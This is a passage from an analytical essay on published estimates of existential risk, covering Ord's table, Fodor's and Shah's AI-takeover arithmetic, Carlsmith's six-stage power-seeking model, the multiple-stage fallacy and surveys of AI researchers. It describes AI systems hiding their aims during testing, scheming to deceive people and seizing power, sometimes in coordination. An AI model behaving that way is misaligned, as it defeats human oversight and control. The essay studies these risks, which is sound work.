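Other people's estimates support Aird. Aird's (2020) database of published figures includes a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which estimates the chance that civilisation collapses for good or all human life ends within a hundred years. Their figure for asteroids is 0.00013%, almost the same as Ord's. Their figures for nuclear war (0.005%) and supervolcanoes (0.00003%) are 20 times and over 300 times lower than his. Their definition leaves out dystopia, but that can't explain so large a gap for supervolcanoes. Vasco Grilo's figure for extinction by nuclear war, which is itself far too confident, is more than a million times lower than Ord's for existential catastrophe.

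The possible error is also lopsided for the largest estimates. Aird points out that the true risk from AI could be 100 times lower than 10%, but it can't be 100 times higher. Ord argues that readers who would put the risk at 1 in 100 are fairly close to his view, since a modest amount of evidence would move someone from one figure to the other. To raise an estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be 11 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. He adds that even a risk of 1 in 1,000 would deserve serious attention worldwide. That is a fair defence of working on the problem, but an AI risk that low would remove much of the case for calling this century uniquely dangerous.

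### What Ord has said since 2020

Four years after the book, Ord reviewed the four best-known dangers in his lecture. He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, that the risk from nuclear war had risen, and that for pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new numbers. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. A risk could double without changing its rounded entry in the table.

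On climate, Ord noted that emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes matter because most of the existential risk lies in the extreme cases. People reduced the danger by emitting less, while the narrower range suggests that it was never as great as it seemed. When a reader pointed out that scientists now expect serious damage at lower temperatures than before, Ord agreed that "mixed" might be a better description of climate too.

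Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and because the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in early 2026. Ord thought that stockpiles would probably grow again, which weakens the reasoning behind his original estimate of 1 in 1,000, since it depended on the size of current arsenals. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had also left the field.

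Covid showed that scientists could produce vaccines within a year, faster than experts had thought possible. It also showed that countries stop cooperating after a few months, and that even a disaster on that scale doesn't persuade governments to spend much on preventing the next one. Ord added that language models could help people learn how to build a pathogen.

Ord's view of AI has changed more than his numbers. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games, and he had in mind a scenario in which such an agent seizes control. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which were not inherently agents and had absorbed a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. Ord found this somewhat reassuring, along with governments' new interest in the subject, but he feared that the race between the world's largest companies would push laboratories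 into riskier releases. In an interview published as *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he described how reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had since made language models pursue goals and sometimes scheme to deceive people. This greatly weakens one of the main reasons for calling the AI picture mixed in 2024, that language models were not inherently agents.

### One in six as the chance of extinction

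In May 2026 the Australian politician Andrew Leigh gave a lecture in Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act", then gives Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe". He had already used the figure in a 2023 speech in Melbourne, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*. Even people close to Ord mistake his figure for the chance of extinction alone. The introduction to the interview by Wiblin and colleagues gives it as humanity's chance "of being extinguished this century".

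The size of the error is unknown, because Ord doesn't divide his estimates between extinction and other kinds of existential catastrophe. It could be large, since more than half of the total comes from AI, and Ord writes in *The Precipice* that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity".

The difference matters for Leigh because he adds up human welfare over time and multiplies it by a survival term, which equals one while humanity exists and drops to zero when it dies out. That term would stay at one in a permanent dystopia, or in a world run by AI in which people live on. The loss would have to appear as lower welfare, and the formula would not show how large it was. Leigh does say that a catastrophe which ruled out recovery might belong in the same category as extinction, but one in six is still not the right probability to use for his survival term.

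### Other authors' totals

Aird's database also contains overall figures from other writers. People usually quote them alongside Ord's, though most are estimates of something different.

| Author and date | What might happen | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, philosopher, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None stated | Probably at least 25% |
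| Martin Rees, astronomer, 2003 | The end of present civilisation on Earth | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher, 2019–2020 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 17% |

Leslie's 30% covers five centuries, so if the risk is spread evenly it is about 7% a century, less than half of Ord's 17%. Rees gives the highest number, but for the mildest outcome, since another civilisation could follow the fall of the present one. Bostrom's 25% can't be converted into a rate because he gives no period.

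Only MacAskill and Ord estimate nearly the same thing over nearly the same time, and Ord's figure is about 13 times MacAskill's after the latter is adjusted to a full century. They helped to found effective altruism and had worked together for years, so unfamiliarity with each other's arguments can't explain much of the gap, and neither can different definitions. If the risk stayed constant, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 380 years at Ord's rate and about 5,500 years at MacAskill's. Ord infers from his own figure that the present period of danger can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high estimate of risk tends to make prevention less valuable.

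Many individuals have estimated the risk from AI alone, and the figures in Aird's database range from 0.05% to 50%. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that a failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, but he said that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Ord's probability for AI is no higher, although it covers a century and includes outcomes other than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

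The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which its two authors republished in October 2026, treats Hinton's second remark as the important one. Probabilities usually come from some tested method, so people trust a claim about risk more when it includes a number. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such method behind them, and the essay argues that a government can't justify costly restrictions to the public with what amounts to a guess. Ord's table is open to this complaint. He says that his estimates draw on more than the arguments in his chapters, so a reader who disagrees with the 1 in 30 for pandemics can't find the step they dispute. But a government that does nothing about AI is also relying on a guess that the risk is small. The essay establishes only that officials should demand the reasons behind a number and judge it by those reasons.

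### Whether ranking inflates the largest risk

A more technical criticism is that the top estimate on any list of dangers will probably be too high, even if the researcher who made it has no general bias. When a researcher estimates the risk from many threats and makes a random error in each, the threats that rank highest will tend to be ones whose risk was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Firms face a version of it in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so careful firms bid less than they think it is worth.

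In June 2026 titotal simulated the effect in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. The simulation had four main steps:

1. It drew true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law, with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. At ten times a given probability, threats were 100 times rarer.
2. It multiplied each true probability by a random error. The errors were as likely to be too high as too low, and about a third of them were larger than a factor of 100.
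3. It capped any estimate above 100% at 100% and picked out the threat with the highest estimate.
4. It repeated this thousands of times and compared the top estimate with the truth.

The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher would have believed the top threat had a 6.6% chance of ending humanity, when its true chance was 0.00002%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the inputs. With 10 threats instead of 100, the overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million. Ord's table has about a dozen entries, but titotal argues that researchers considered and dismissed many more, and that those count too. Increasing the typical error by one power of ten increases the overestimate about a hundredfold. Even a researcher who habitually underestimates threats by a factor of 1,000 overestimates the top-ranked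 one about tenfold. titotal did find that the effect disappears under some combinations of few threats, small errors, a wide spread of true risks and a strong bias against doom.

A commenter objected that the choice of inputs fully explains the result. In the simulation, the true risks range from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, while the errors span eight powers of ten. The commenter thought the range of risks was much too narrow and the range of errors probably too wide. titotal then tried a wider range of true risks and smaller errors, with a typical error of about a factor of 30 instead of 100. The median overestimate dropped from a factor of 60,000 to a factor of over 100. Another reader defended the original conclusion, arguing that widening the range of true risks by adding more threats also adds more chances to make a huge mistake.

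The commenter is right about the range, and the problem is more serious than the exchange suggests. Under titotal's power law, nine out of ten threats have true risks within a factor of ten of the minimum. Real hazards, such as stellar explosions and supervolcanoes, differ by far more than that. When threats are almost equally dangerous and the errors in estimating them are enormous, a ranking mostly reflects the errors.

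A probability also can't exceed 100%, so a risk can be overestimated by a factor of 50,000 only if the true risk is below 1 in 50,000. The simulation starts from true risks that small. titotal set the minimum at 1 in 10 million so that the simulated estimates would resemble published ones. That choice is reasonable only if researchers' errors are as large as the simulation assumes. If their errors are smaller, the same published estimates would imply much larger true risks.

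The size of the correction therefore depends on how wrong people usually are. titotal estimates this from how widely experts disagree. In one survey, which titotal reported in an earlier article, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. But the spread of survey answers may be a poor guide to the errors of someone who has studied the subject for a decade. If Ord's factor of three described his typical error, the same arithmetic would give a median overestimate of no more than about fivefold on a list of ten. If Aird is right that the estimates could be wrong by several powers of ten, the correction could be very large.

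Random errors should also lead different researchers to rank different risks highest, just as the top risk changes from run to run in the simulation. In practice, researchers keep ranking AI, engineered disease and nuclear war highest. titotal's explanation is that they know and influence one another, so they may share the same original mistake. The same problem applies to people who estimate only the risk from AI, since they are asked about AI because others had already ranked it highly. Aird's database includes a similar warning that its estimates are unlikely to be very independent. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that the ranking is right, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

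The argument is strongest as a reason to distrust comparisons between well-understood and poorly understood dangers. In another version of the simulation, estimates were typically off by a factor of ten for half of the threats and by a factor of 100 for the other half. The top threat in the more uncertain half seemed 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the better-known half, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war. A careful estimator can correct for this by starting from how dangerous such threats usually turn out to be and adjusting only a little for speculative arguments. Ord may have done some of this in his head, but he doesn't describe it.

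### Lower figures for pandemics and AI

Judging whether AI belongs at the top requires arguments about AI, which a statistical correction can't supply. In 2020 James Fodor critically reviewed Ord's two largest named risks and arrived at far lower numbers, which Aird added to the database. Fodor put engineered pandemics at 0.0002% and AI at 0.05%, against Ord's 3.3% and 10%. He warned readers not to take his figures very seriously, and offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

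Fodor's main point about pandemics is that it is hard to kill everyone. If about 7,000 survivors would be enough to continue the species, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's population. The deadliest known infection that passes readily between people, a strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those who catch it. A disease that deadly might also be detected too early to spread everywhere. A group that wanted to design something worse would need to test it on many people without anyone noticing. Fodor adds that advances in biology also help the far larger number of people working on vaccines and treatments.

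These are good reasons to think that it would be very hard for disease to cause human extinction. They count for less against Ord's estimate, which also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, whereas Fodor's covers extinction only. Fodor does argue that past societies survived terrible losses. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and civilisation continued in Mesoamerica after epidemics and conquest killed up to 90% of the population. In both cases, though, people elsewhere had escaped the worst of it, which might not be true in a worldwide pandemic.

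On AI, Fodor accepts Ord's 50% chance that machines will outperform people within the century, but he doubts that greater intelligence would let them take control. Human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously, so he thinks power must depend on cooperation and accumulated knowledge more than on intelligence. He also points out that Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the greatest minds of their time. He therefore gives only a 10% chance that such an AI could take over, a 10% chance that it would have a reason to, and a 10% chance that the result would be permanent or fatal. Multiplying these by 50% gives 0.05%.

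The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the argument depends too much on the word "intelligence". He said future AI systems might exceed humans in whatever abilities let people dominate the world. He saw no reason a machine couldn't win people over through a screen, as everyone was doing during the pandemic. He also thought it very unlikely that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later change its mind, so he raised Fodor's last 10% estimate to 99%.

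Shah got about 1% when he put his own numbers into Fodor's four steps. But he thought the steps described the wrong scenario, a single AI seizing power. He expected many AI systems to exist at once, and thought it more likely that a large share of them would want power and coordinate to take it. His answer rose to about 8%, mostly because he replaced the two middle steps with one that allowed for this. That is close to Ord's 10% and about 160 times Fodor's figure.

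## Estimates built by multiplying steps

Shah's estimate rose from about 1% to about 8% when he rearranged Fodor's steps, so such estimates depend on how the author divides the catastrophe into steps as well as on the probability assigned to each step.

The author splits the catastrophe into stages that must all happen, estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three stages,

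P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" matters because one failure can make another more likely. Suppose a building's smoke alarm and sprinklers each fail in one fire out of ten. If the failures are independent, both fail in one fire out of a hundred. But if both run on the same power supply, and only a power cut can stop either of them, they always fail together, in one fire out of ten.

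Ord's figure for AI has two stages, and a published figure for permanent totalitarianism has three. The best-known calculation of this kind has six.

### Six stages to an AI takeover

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take control from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He worried that an AI system that plans ahead may try to get and keep power, because power is useful for almost any objective. If the system's objectives are not the ones its makers intended, they will want to stop it. The system will then have a reason to resist, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

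| What happens by 2070, given the stages before it | Carlsmith's probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
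| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first stage was a forecast of how fast AI would progress. Carlsmith used "highly capable" to mean better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. In the second stage, he left a 20% chance that nobody would have much reason to build systems that plan and understand power, because collections of narrower tools might do the same work.

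In the third stage, he thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, since people can limit its abilities, train it not to grab power and test it before release. But a system might hide its aims during testing, and competing companies might release one they knew was risky.

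The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth stage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to give some warning, but doubted that every developer would heed it. He gave the fifth stage only 40% because damage on that scale is still very far from a takeover. His figures imply about an 8% chance that people suffer such a disaster and then regain control, and about a 5% chance that they lose control for good.

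The last stage is a moral judgement as much as a prediction. People might live on under AI systems they could not remove, and someone who expected those systems to create a good future would give this stage a much lower probability. Carlsmith's 5% is therefore a probability of existential catastrophe, and the probability of extinction by this route would be lower.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he put low and high values into every stage, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

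In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which stages he changed. Greater confidence that such AI was coming could explain nearly all of the increase, since setting the first two stages to 100% and leaving the others alone gives 9.9%. AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which removes much of the doubt behind the second stage. The 2021 calculation needs new estimates for at least the first two stages before it can be used today.

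Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He set no deadline and didn't break the estimate into stages, so it isn't strictly an update of the 5%. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superhuman AI safe, and the work had made him more pessimistic. The plan can work only if, by luck, the problem doesn't require major scientific advances, or if AI systems quickly do a great deal of research that people will struggle to check.

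### Whether a long chain lowers the answer

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning was flawed. His most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. A candidate who still leads after most of his rivals have dropped out has shown that he is strong, so his chance of surviving the next stage should be well above 50%.

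The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways in which it could have affected his own estimate.

When people estimate a later stage, they may fail to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. The 40% for Carlsmith's fifth stage applies to a world in which dangerous systems were easier to build than safe ones, companies released them anyway, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. A forecaster who pictured today's world instead might say 10%, and that change alone would cut the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

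Forecasters may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If six stages each have a true probability of 95%, the catastrophe has a 74% chance of happening. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% will get 26%, and each added stage will make the estimate too low by a larger factor. The same caution can also raise an estimate. Someone who gives 40% to a stage with a true probability of 2% will make the catastrophe look 20 times too likely.

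Lastly, the catastrophe may happen even if one of the stages doesn't. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, scientists might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound, even for the one kind of catastrophe he studied. He would have added a percentage point or two for the missing routes, a small correction compared with his range of 1% to 40%.

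The obvious remedy is to use fewer stages. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak support for the original figure, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and, as he admits, was by then used to thinking in six stages. Leaving a claim whole can also hide how many things have to go wrong, as he replied to a critic in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. titotal likewise thinks Silver was right to consider the stages of a campaign, since ignoring them would have meant overrating earlier outsiders who led the polls for a few weeks and then faded.

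A deeper objection is that an author could instead list what has to go right: researchers must find a way to make AI safe, every leading company must adopt it, governments must stop anyone who refuses, and the method must keep working as systems improve. At 80% each, those four steps give a 41% chance of safety, and so a 59% chance that something fails. Some of those failures would be recoverable, so 59% is too high as a probability of catastrophe. All the biases that made the first chain's estimate of the risk too low would also make this one too high. Carlsmith's appendix includes versions worded in terms of humanity surviving, but these only negate each of his six stages. They still assume that a single success is enough to prevent the catastrophe, so they don't test this objection.

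In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated probabilities for the same six stages. Their median estimates for the first three (80%, 90% and 58%) were higher than Carlsmith's, and those for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%) were much lower. These multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median estimate for all six together was 1%. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain the gap, although part of it could be arithmetic, since multiplying the medians for each stage does not generally give the median of people's final answers.

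Estimating each stage separately also helps show where people disagree, which totals of 5% and 1% alone would not. The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely to be built than Carlsmith did, but they were far more confident that people would contain it. The largest disagreement is over the fifth stage, where Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the superforecasters' 5%. The superforecasters' 40% for the last stage reflects a different view of what counts as a catastrophe, so evidence about AI may never resolve that disagreement.

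### When the average and the typical result differ

Carlsmith gave one number for each stage, although he was unsure of all of them. Some people argue that if he had allowed for this uncertainty, his estimate of the risk would have been much lower.

Take a catastrophe that needs two stages. The evidence leaves two possibilities for each: its probability is either 90% or 10%, and both are equally credible. If the two stages are independent, there are four equally likely combinations:

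- 90% × 90% = 81%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 10% × 10% = 1%

The mean of the four results is 25%, the same as multiplying the average for each stage, 50% × 50%. The median is 9%. Three of the four combinations are below the mean because the product is high only when both numbers are high. The gap between the mean and the median widens as more stages are added.

| Number of stages | Mean | Median |
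|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |

titotal gives the general rule: when someone multiplies many numbers that each have some independent error, the results tend to spread over several powers of ten. Most are small and a few are very large.

In 2022, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's stages that left out whether advanced AI would be invented. Multiplying the typical answer for each stage gives a risk of 18.7%. A simulation instead picked one person's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. The geometric mean, an average that a few large values hardly affect, was 1.6%. Some readers may conclude that the true risk is probably under 3%, and that people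 who say 10% or 20% have overlooked their own uncertainty.

That conclusion confuses two different numbers. Somebody who doesn't know which of the four combinations in the example is true should give the catastrophe a 25% probability. If a hundred planets were in each of the four situations, the catastrophe would happen on about 100 of the 400, even though most of the planets were fairly safe. Uncertainty about the probability is part of the uncertainty about whether the event will happen, and the mean accounts for all of it. In the simulation, the ordinary mean was 9.65%, six times the geometric mean.

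Even 9.65% may understate the risk those 42 people believed in. The simulation drew each answer from a different person, so it combined optimists about one stage with pessimists about the next. Real people are more consistent, because whatever makes someone doubt that AI will be easy to control probably also makes them doubt that governments will react in time. When each person's answers are kept together, the mean rises to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. The same happens in the example. If both stages are always high together or low together, the only possible results are 81% and 1%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

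There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean to pool different people's forecasts, since it has done well in tests on questions whose answers later became known. But when used this way, it summarises opinions, and those tests used ordinary questions, on which forecasters are rarely wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The spread of results also matters because a world with an 81% risk and a world with a 1% risk call for very different policies, and a plan designed for 25% might suit neither. Research that could distinguish the two would be valuable. In the simulation, Carlsmith's fifth stage was one of the best clues, because the worlds with a high total risk were mostly those in which a dangerous system could go on to overpower everyone. The superforecasters had also disagreed with him most about this stage.

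### Several methods applied to one hazard

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can give a very different estimate than another method would for the same danger. Engineered disease is a good test because people have estimated its risk in several ways.

| Source | Method | What might happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | One author's judgement | Existential catastrophe within a century | 3.3% |
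| 2008 survey | Median answer of experts | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extrapolation from past wars | Extinction through biological warfare within a century | 0.005% |
| Fodor | A critic's own estimate | Extinction within a century | 0.0002% |

The highest figure is more than 16,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The survey and the extrapolation both estimate extinction risk but still differ by a factor of 400, partly because Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted only wars in the extrapolation.

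Their figure is also a product of stages, and two of them are guesses: that one in ten of the deadliest wars would be fought with biological weapons, and that one in ten of those would end in extinction. Changing both guesses to one half would make the answer 25 times higher, and nothing in the history of war would contradict it. The result may therefore depend on guesses as heavily as a survey's does, even though the calculation begins with hundreds of recorded wars and can look much more solid.

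The importance of this disagreement depends on how the estimates are used. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that not every use needs an accurate probability. Deciding which of two dangers deserves attention first requires only knowing which is more likely, and groups that want to work together may need only a bound they can all accept. The estimates for engineered disease are useless for setting a budget, since they would justify sums that differ ten-thousandfold. They are slightly more useful for ranking risks, because even Fodor's estimate is twice Ord's estimate for asteroids, though such a small margin means little when the estimates are so uncertain.

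Rowe and Beard also warn against taking a claim out of its original context. A rough value that is good enough for an economist's calculation may be unsuitable for deciding how to spend money on prevention. People have misused the Stern Review's 0.1% in this way.

Some estimates give a range instead of a single number. Rowe and Beard cite one by Barrett and colleagues, who were 90% confident that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7% a year. At a constant rate, that means between 0.1% and near certainty over a century. Officials and journalists tend to handle such ranges badly. Some report a number from the middle or one end as the estimate, while others decide that so wide a range means nobody knows anything and the danger can be ignored. Rowe and Beard argue that if further research fails to bring down a high upper end, that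 is itself a reason to take the risk seriously. Averaging over the range supports their argument, because 7% will dominate the average if it has any real credibility.

Here, though, history can rule out part of the range. Both countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk had been 7% a year throughout, they would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding nuclear war until now. The rate may have changed, but 7% is hard to believe as a long-run average.

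Records can test this stage because a nuclear war is less extreme than human extinction, and the years without one are evidence of how likely it is. They can also show how often the countries have come close to one. Martin Hellman, whose work Rowe and Beard describe, used the frequency of past nuclear near misses as a step in estimating the probability of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Splitting a catastrophe into steps is most useful when it separates the steps for which there is evidence from those for which there is none. A chain of estimates can use the record of near misses, which a single judgement about nuclear extinction would obscure, and leave judgement for the later steps: whether a crisis becomes a war, whether the war destroys civilisation, and whether the survivors recover.

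For those later stages, Rowe and Beard recommend using structured questioning of experts more often and reporting how confident the experts are in each probability they give.

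## Surveys of experts

Most surveys of experts are much simpler than the structured questioning that Rowe and Beard recommend. The organisers ask each person for a probability, rarely ask for the reasons behind it, and publish the median answer.

### The Oxford conference of 2008

In July 2008, attendees of the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey, giving their best guesses at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 19% for human extinction from any cause, along with medians for particular causes.

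| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
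| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

For natural pandemics, the median estimate for extinction is one-hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. For AI the two medians are the same, which suggests that participants expected an AI capable of killing a billion people to kill everyone.

Respondents ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Twelve years later, Ord did not estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately, but included it among five dangers with a combined estimate of 1 in 50. Experts' rankings can depend a good deal on what people in their field are worried about at the time.

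The 19% estimate is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report the number of respondents, the response rate or the mean, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. The medians also leave out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to find an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen. A form that lists eight kinds of disaster makes this bias more likely. They advised readers to take the results with "a grain of salt".

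### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a much larger series of surveys since 2016. For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

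Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question came in three versions, which the researchers assigned at random. In all three, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the time frame differed.

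| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

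The median in the last row is twice the median in the second. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The groups were random and fairly large, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The medians for these two versions were also 5% and 10% in 2022.

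The hundred-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Respondents may think any such AI catastrophe would happen within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The first row has the lowest mean, even though respondents had to assume that extremely capable AI would exist. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the probability they gave the worst one, and some may have classed disempowerment as bad rather than as the worst outcome.

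High answers from a minority pull the means far above the medians, so the mean of 16.2% is not what a typical AI researcher believes. At least a quarter of those who answered the version about future AI advances gave 19% or more. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that it was the right way to combine uncertain stages, but anyone who suspects that many of the highest answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median.

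The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2019 survey in which another team asked authors from two of the same conferences about the same range of outcomes. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, which makes the stability of the 5% figure less impressive. AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The typical estimate is a few per cent, and the data don't support a more precise figure.

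Respondents might also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. When researchers asked the public for odds instead of a percentage, estimates fell from 5% to one in 15 million. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole-number percentage would write 0 or 1. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it works less well for people who had no number in mind and chose one that sounded small.

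### How well AI researchers forecast AI

Other answers in the 2023 survey give reason to doubt that AI researchers are good at forecasting. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify.

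Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Since the respondents misjudged the speed of AI by this much, they may also have misjudged its dangers, though their estimates of the danger could be either too high or too low.

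AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The latest published answers in the series date from October 2023, before most of the recent progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey on policy favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The rise may partly reflect the different wording of the two questions, and neither gives a probability of catastrophe.

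### Whether the questions suggest their answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. He objected in particular that respondents had to assume in some questions that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

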